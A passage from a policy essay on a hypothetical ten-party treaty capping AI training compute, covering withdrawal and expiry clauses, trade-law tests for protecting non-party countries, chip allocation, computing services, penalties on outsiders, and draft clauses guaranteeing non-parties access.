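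> No party may give notice of withdrawal in the first two years. After that, withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice. A party that cancels its notice must give a new 12 months' notice if it later decides to leave.

Each party would be committed for at least three years, and none could revive an old withdrawal notice, as North Korea claimed to do in 2003. The clause is hardest on a government that sees a non-party overtaking it. If the other parties won't raise the cap in response, that government may break it.

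> The cap triples when the limits end, triples again after six months and stops applying after a year. During that year the parties announce training runs above the last cap in advance and keep admitting inspectors. Duties to protect confidential information do not expire.

This clause spreads the increase in model size over a year and protects secrets that inspectors have already learned, but it relies on cooperation between governments that have just chosen to stop cooperating.

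> The limits may not be renewed beyond eight years in total. To continue them, the parties must ratify a new agreement.

The first term and two renewals would last eight years in total, after which supporters of the cap would have to make their case again to national legislatures. This would help prevent limits from continuing out of habit. It would also recreate the problem New START had in 2026, because a third of the US Senate plus one could end a cap that was still needed. Negotiations on the new agreement should therefore begin by the sixth year.

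## How to avoid harming countries outside the agreement

The sample clauses so far protect the ten parties from one another, but the agreement could also harm the more than 180 other countries in several ways. If the parties make or export fewer AI chips, buyers elsewhere get less and pay more. Outsiders can lose rented computing power or hosted models faster, because the supplier only has to close an account. If the parties keep their test results to themselves, a foreign power company won't know which attacks the newest models make possible. The most extreme measures are sanctions and military force, which MIRI's draft allows against non-parties that try to build superintelligence.

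Outsiders would also benefit without accepting any limits themselves. If the limits make a catastrophe less likely, they do so for every country. Non-party companies could also win customers from developers held back by the cap, as South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers did in the 1980s. But the harm would be less evenly spread than the reduction in risk, because the chip shortage would mainly affect countries that were about to build data centres.

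### Three tests from trade policy

Trade economists have worked on a similar problem for decades. When some countries remove the tariffs between them, they tend to buy more from one another and less from everyone else.

Article XXIV:5 of GATT, now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, addresses harm to outsiders by limiting the trade barriers they face. After a customs union forms, its duties and other trade rules for outsiders "shall not on the whole be higher or more restrictive", as quoted in the WTO's guide to the article. According to the NUS Centre for International Law (2021), this means that outsiders should not find trade with the group any more restrictive than before.

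A country outside a trade bloc can lose sales even if the tariffs it faces stay the same, because its competitors inside the bloc no longer pay them. The economist John McMillan therefore proposed a rule in 1993 that the volume of trade between members and non-members must not fall.

The Kemp-Wan theorem, published in 1976, shows that a customs union can meet such a test without any of its members losing. Panagariya, in *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, explains the logic, which runs roughly as follows:

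1. The members hold their combined trade with the outside world fixed, good by good. Outsiders sell and buy the same amounts at the same prices, so they are neither better nor worse off.
2. The members still have all the goods they had before, so everyone inside could go on consuming exactly what they used to.
3. The members remove the barriers between them. Production moves to whichever member can do it most cheaply, so the total gain inside is zero or more.
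4. They set a common external tariff at the level that keeps outside trade at the frozen amounts.
5. Members that gain compensate members that lose.

Suppose country A imports $100-p$ tonnes of steel when steel costs $p$ dollars a tonne at home. Country B exports $p-20$ tonnes when it receives $p$ dollars a tonne, and country C sells any amount at 40 dollars a tonne. If A charges both a tariff of 20 dollars a tonne, steel costs 60 dollars in A, which imports 20 tonnes from each. A and B then form a union. If they keep the 20-dollar tariff on C, B sells 40 tonnes and C sells nothing, even though C faces no higher barrier than before.

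To keep C's sales at 20 tonnes, the union needs a price at which $100-p-20=p-20$, which gives $p=50$. B now sells 30 tonnes, C still sells 20, and the tariff on C falls to 10 dollars. B's producers gain 250 dollars. A loses 150 dollars because it gives up more tariff revenue than its buyers save. The union as a whole gains 100 dollars, but A gains only if B pays it more than 150 dollars.

The theorem assumes competitive markets, governments that actually make these payments, and outsiders that don't respond. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, argues that a union may be unable to guarantee itself a gain if outsiders adjust their tariffs against it.

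McMillan's test, that a bloc's trade with outsiders must not fall, suits countries outside an AI agreement better than a looser test would, though it may be stricter than necessary for trade blocs. Wei and Frankel (1998), in *Open Regionalism in a World of Continental Trade Blocs*, modelled three continents with two countries each and an initial tariff of 30 per cent. When each continent formed a bloc, the blocs had to cut their tariffs on outsiders by 40 per cent to pass McMillan's test, but a cut of less than 4 per cent was enough to leave every country better off. Every country in the model belongs to a bloc, and its gains from that bloc make up for its losses from the others. Most countries outside an AI agreement would have no second bloc to join, so they would lack those offsetting gains.

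### Why the tests do not fit export limits

Trade lawyers apply the Article XXIV test mainly to imports. The WTO rules for applying it compare weighted average tariff rates and duties collected, using import statistics. But an AI agreement could halve the world's supply of chips without changing any tariffs.

McMillan's test could also miss the damage, because total trade might hold steady if the parties bought more coffee while selling fewer chips. The value of chip exports could even rise as their number fell, if prices rose enough. *Regionalism and the Rest of the World* argues that non-members' welfare depends more closely on what they import than on their share of members' markets, so a test for AI should count the computing power that reaches outsiders.

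A promise to keep selling to non-parties would also need a better baseline than last year's sales. If non-parties bought 200 units last year and would have bought 400 this year, a promise of 200 gives them half of what they would have had.

The Kemp-Wan theorem does not apply to AI agreements, for a more basic reason. A customs union can protect outsiders because removing barriers makes its members richer, whereas a compute cap removes no barriers and makes the parties poorer in the short run in exchange for safety. The theorem also assumes that holding exports to outsiders at their previous level is harmless, but outsiders could use chips exported by the parties for the training runs the agreement was meant to prevent.

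Other GATT rules apply more directly to export limits. Article XI generally forbids them, and a 1988 ruling found that Japan had violated it. *The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade*, as published by the Marxists Internet Archive, makes an exception for temporary limits that relieve critical shortages of essential products, but parties that created the shortage on purpose would have trouble relying on it. Under Article XIII, in the WTO's text, a country may not restrict exports to one member unless it similarly restricts exports of the same product to all third countries. A cap on total chip production might not count as an export restriction, but reserving chips for domestic buyers probably would.

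Article XXI, the security exception, could override both rules. It allows a government to take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when goods are supplied to a military establishment or during an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. Parties to an AI agreement would have a fairly strong case for denying chips to a hostile army and a weaker one for denying them to a Brazilian hospital group. Article XXI also covers action taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution would strengthen the legal case for the restrictions.

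Winning that argument would protect the parties from a legal claim, but the Brazilian hospitals would still be short of chips. Countries that care about harm to outsiders therefore have to limit it in the agreement itself.

### Sharing a smaller supply of chips

Suppose the parties make 1,000 units of chips a year, keep 800 and sell 200 to non-parties. The agreement then cuts production to 700.

| Rule | Non-parties get | Change | Parties keep | Change |
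|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 200 | – | 800 | – |
| Proportional cut | 140 | −30% | 560 | −30% |
| No-harm floor | 200 | 0 | 500 | −37.5% |
| No exports | 0 | −100% | 700 | −12.5% |

Only the parties agreed to lose anything, so the proportional cut is less fair than it looks, even though everyone loses the same share. The floor puts the whole loss on the parties. Banning exports would be the easiest choice for the parties' own companies, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious when the parties say that safety requires a ban.

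If the parties set no rule, the chips go to the highest bidders, and non-parties could easily end up with fewer than 140 units. Guaranteeing non-parties a minimum quantity doesn't control the price, so they could get all 200 units and still pay far more for them.

The floor has a serious safety problem. If each unit is 1,000 H100 chips, 200 units in one cluster could reach a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about six days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, with no inspector watching. Developers from the party countries would also have a reason to move their training there, because their own supply would have fallen by more than a third.

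But the proportional cut would take 60 units from non-parties, which would hurt them and add almost no safety. With 140 units, the same run would still take only eight or nine days. The danger comes from large unmonitored clusters, which either rule would allow.

A better rule would limit the size of unmonitored clusters. A buyer with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the parties could sell lots of that size freely and require monitoring for anything larger. The limit would have to shrink as the cap fell. If the cap dropped to about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ after four years, as in the earlier sample clauses, about a dozen chips could reach it in three years. By then almost all new supply would need monitoring, and the parties could not recall the larger lots they had already sold. They would also have to stop buyers from secretly combining their lots.

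### Selling computing time instead

The parties could keep all 700 units in monitored data centres and sell non-parties the computing time that 200 units would have given them. Non-parties could then run models and train smaller ones, and inspectors would notice any training run above the cap.

This could leave the parties with more chips than the chip floor would. Suppose the non-parties' own chips would have been in use 60 per cent of the time, while chips in a large shared data centre are in use 80 per cent of the time. The shared data centre can then do the same work with 150 units instead of 200, and the parties keep 550, almost as many as under the proportional cut.

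Non-parties would still have good reasons to prefer chips to the service. They can go on using a chip they own after relations with the seller break down, but a supplier can cut off a service at once. A health ministry may be unwilling or legally unable to keep patient records on foreign servers. Renting also does little to create a local industry. And if the agreement ended after four years, a country that had only rented would have no chips of its own.

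Two arrangements fall between these options. A non-party could own the chips and keep them on its own territory, in a data centre that admits the parties' inspectors. The parties could also sell chips with restricted connections to other chips, so that buyers could not easily link them into a large training cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that countries could export such chips to states not allowed ordinary ones. Manufacturers would first have to develop these chips, and buyers would try to get around the restriction.

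For the first year or two, the most practical mix seems to be small lots of ordinary chips and access to computing services. This would meet a quantity test without sending hundreds of thousands of unmonitored chips to one place. But countries outside the agreement would depend on the parties for those services, so their right to them needs legal protection.

### Chips for countries that pass inspection

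Belfield's larger proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency has found to be following its safeguards. A country that failed could apply again after fixing the problems.

He would build it in four phases. The first is a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number and records who owns it, which could start with reports from just six companies. The second adds random audits and a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing. In the third, manufacturers add security features, such as a location check that times the chip's reply to a signal. The members withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the fourth phase.

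The controls are much narrower than those in MIRI's draft, which cover the processors in ordinary phones. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the controlled AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A non-party could therefore still import nearly all its electronics.

Belfield raises several objections to his own proposal. The controls would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, though he notes that existing controls already do. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement could seem to divide the world unfairly. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to pass an inspection. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, although Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

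Belfield does not make clear whether a country could qualify for access without joining the agency. In one passage he bases access on compliance with the safeguards, but elsewhere he limits it to countries that take part in the agency. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. A country might then have to satisfy inspectors from a body that would not admit it. Certification protects countries outside the agency only if they can obtain it without political approval.

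### Which safeguards would help

Open accession is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Any country that meets published conditions can join, and the parties cannot refuse it for other reasons. Britain's wait to join the Arctic fishing agreement shows why the parties should set the conditions before anyone applies. But open accession doesn't help a country that can't afford inspections, or one like Taiwan whose status keeps it out of treaties.

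Countries that comply with the agreement without joining it need the same treatment as parties, as the Montreal Protocol allowed. The parties lose little by this, because a country that keeps to the cap and admits inspectors is doing what they wanted. It might never join, since it would already have most of the benefits, but its compliance matters more for safety than its membership.

Access guarantees deal with the harm most directly. They should cover quantity and price, and require notice before a supplier cuts anyone off. GATT's rules for countries that restrict imports to protect their currency reserves are a modest precedent. Those countries must avoid unnecessarily damaging others' commercial interests, and they may not unreasonably block imports of the "minimum commercial quantities" needed to keep regular trade going.

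Compensation is harder to calculate. Suppose non-parties receive 140,000 chips a year instead of 200,000, and the price per chip rises by a fifth from about $31,000. They pay roughly $875 million more for the chips they still get. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, they also lose about $190 million in value on the 60,000 chips they no longer buy. The total is a little over $1 billion a year, not counting businesses that never start.

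The parties would probably answer that outsiders had gained more from the lower risk of catastrophe than they had lost. Nobody can reliably measure that gain, so a party could use it to dismiss any claim for compensation. The parties should therefore leave it out when they calculate what they owe. Even then, legislatures are unlikely to vote for cash payments to foreign chip buyers, and extra computing time would be easier to deliver.

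Consultation takes little effort, but countries outside the agreement also need a remedy if it fails. Under the same GATT rules on currency reserves, a country whose trade suffers from another's restrictions can ask for talks. If the restrictions break the rules and the other country refuses to change them, the GATT members can release the injured country from some of its obligations towards that country. A country outside an AI agreement has no obligations under it to be released from, so the parties could instead give it a right to bring complaints to an independent panel. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty create rights for non-parties. The parties could also follow GATT practice and presume that a broken guarantee has caused harm.

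A review before each renewal would catch harms nobody expected. It should cover the prices outsiders pay, their delivery times, the services they have lost and the safety information they have received. It has to finish before the deadline for objecting to a renewal, or the parties will decide without it.

### The case for penalties

Some economists would argue that treating outsiders this well undermines the agreement, because a country that gets chips, safety information and lower risk without joining has little reason to join. In a three-country model of trade agreements, Saggi, Wong and Yildiz found that requiring members to remove all tariffs between them made the outsider better off but also encouraged it to stay out, which made global free trade less likely.

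The best-known design for penalties comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would persuade many countries to join if the carbon price is no higher than $50. According to the Niskanen Center, a 3 per cent tariff would give countries a strong incentive to join a club with a $25 price.

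The reason for penalties is that each country bears most of the cost of its own restraint while other countries get most of the benefit. Nordhaus estimates that if every country acted alone, carbon prices would average about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

Voluntary coalitions don't solve this, as a simplified version of his model shows. Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting $x$ units costs that country $x^2/2$. A country acting alone cuts one unit. In a coalition of $m$ identical countries, each cuts $m$ units and gets a net benefit of $m^2/2$. If one leaves, the others cut $m-1$ units each, and the country that left gets a net benefit of $(m-1)^2+1/2$.

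| Countries in the coalition | Each gets by staying | One gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Once a coalition has more than three members, a member does better by leaving than by staying. A penalty above 31.5 would keep all ten in the coalition. The penalty has to be larger when the coalition requires more of its members, but a tariff can only impose a limited penalty. Bourany (2024) found that a climate club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax. An AI agreement might similarly need a looser cap to attract many members.

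Penalties would probably make some countries join an AI agreement, just as trade bans seem to have brought countries into the Montreal Protocol. But adding members would help less than it does in a climate club, where each new member cuts total emissions because every country emits carbon dioxide. Very few countries could train a frontier model in the next four years, so punishing the rest for staying out would make them poorer and barely reduce the risk.

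MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of every party, so countries with very large numbers of AI chips have to join. Nordhaus's argument for tariffs on non-members is strong for these countries, but it assumes that governments pursue their national economic welfare. A government that expected AI to decide its security might accept a much larger loss than a tariff could cause.

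### What coercion costs

In June 2026 SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warned that governments were undermining export controls by using them to force concessions. The four international groups that coordinate controls on nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and military technology write rules that don't single out countries, whereas sanctions target one state and try to change its behaviour. SIPRI argues that when the United States and China use export controls as sanctions, other countries lose trust in the whole system.

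Many governments already distrust multilateral export controls. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* reports that critics in developing countries compare the supplier groups to cartels. In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted, with 88 votes in favour, a Chinese resolution that criticised "undue restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. The Elcano paper calls the cartel comparison unfair but still recommends seeking outsiders' support, for which countries could voluntarily endorse a statement of principles and receive investment, training or technology in return.

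An AI agreement would need help from countries outside it to work. Smugglers send chips through third countries, and the parties would depend on customs officers there to stop the shipments. A government that thinks the rules exist to keep it poor has little reason to pay for those inspections. Opposition isn't always permanent, though. SIPRI notes that India and Mexico once objected to the supplier groups and later joined one or more of them.

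Legitimacy alone won't stop a determined government from building a dangerous model, so members also need penalties. But they should not penalise a country merely for staying out of the agreement. A non-party should keep its access to chips and services unless it trains above the cap or lets foreign developers do so on its territory.

### Sample clauses

These clauses continue the hypothetical ten-party agreement, and their numbers are again only starting points.

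> Any state may join if it accepts the limits and inspections. The technical body decides within six months whether the state meets these conditions, and the parties may not add others.

Letting the technical body decide who joins prevents one party from keeping out a rival. But it could make the United States or China less willing to sign, since each would lose control over that decision.

> A non-party that keeps to the limits and accepts the same inspections has the same access to chips, computing services and safety information as a party.

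Only the right to vote would then depend on membership. The wording should also cover places like Taiwan that other governments may not recognise as states.

> Each year the parties offer non-parties at least as much new computing power as non-parties bought in the year before this agreement. They charge non-parties the same prices as their own buyers. This minimum rises in step with any growth in the parties' own supply. A non-party may buy unmonitored chips for clusters that could not reach the cap within three years. The parties offer the rest of the computing power in inspected data centres or as computing services.

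This keeps the floor of 200 units in the example but limits how many chips are unmonitored. In a fast-growing market, non-parties could still get less than they would have without the agreement. The parties would also have to reserve some of the supply for countries that had bought little before, or the richest outsiders would buy it all.

> A supplier may suspend a non-party's computing services only for a breach of the limits or of the contract, and must give 90 days' notice. The technical body may shorten the notice if it finds an immediate danger.

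Ninety days' notice would give a hospital or tax office time to move its work elsewhere, if an alternative exists. Without the exception, a developer could use the notice period to finish a prohibited training run.

> When the parties warn one another about dangerous capabilities, they warn every other country at the same time. They may withhold details that would help an attacker, except from national agencies that agree to protect those details.

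> The parties may restrict trade with a non-party under this agreement only if it trains models above the cap, allows others to do so on its territory, or helps them obtain chips unlawfully. The restrictions cover AI chips and services first, and end once inspectors confirm that the conduct has stopped. This agreement does not authorise the use of force.

The last sentence would make the agreement much easier for outsiders to accept, although it would disappoint anyone who thinks only force could stop a determined state.

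> An independent panel reports on the agreement's effects on non-parties at least three months before the deadline for objecting to a renewal. Non-parties nominate half its members and may bring complaints to it at any time. If the parties have supplied less than they promised, they make up the shortfall within a year and add a tenth. If the panel cannot report because a party has withheld data, the guaranteed supply rises by a tenth.

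The parties would compensate in computing power, so no legislature would have to vote on cash payments. Increasing the supply of computing power when data is missing gives the parties a reason to cooperate with the panel and prevents a party from ending the agreement by blocking the report. The additional computing power would still be subject to the rules on monitored clusters.
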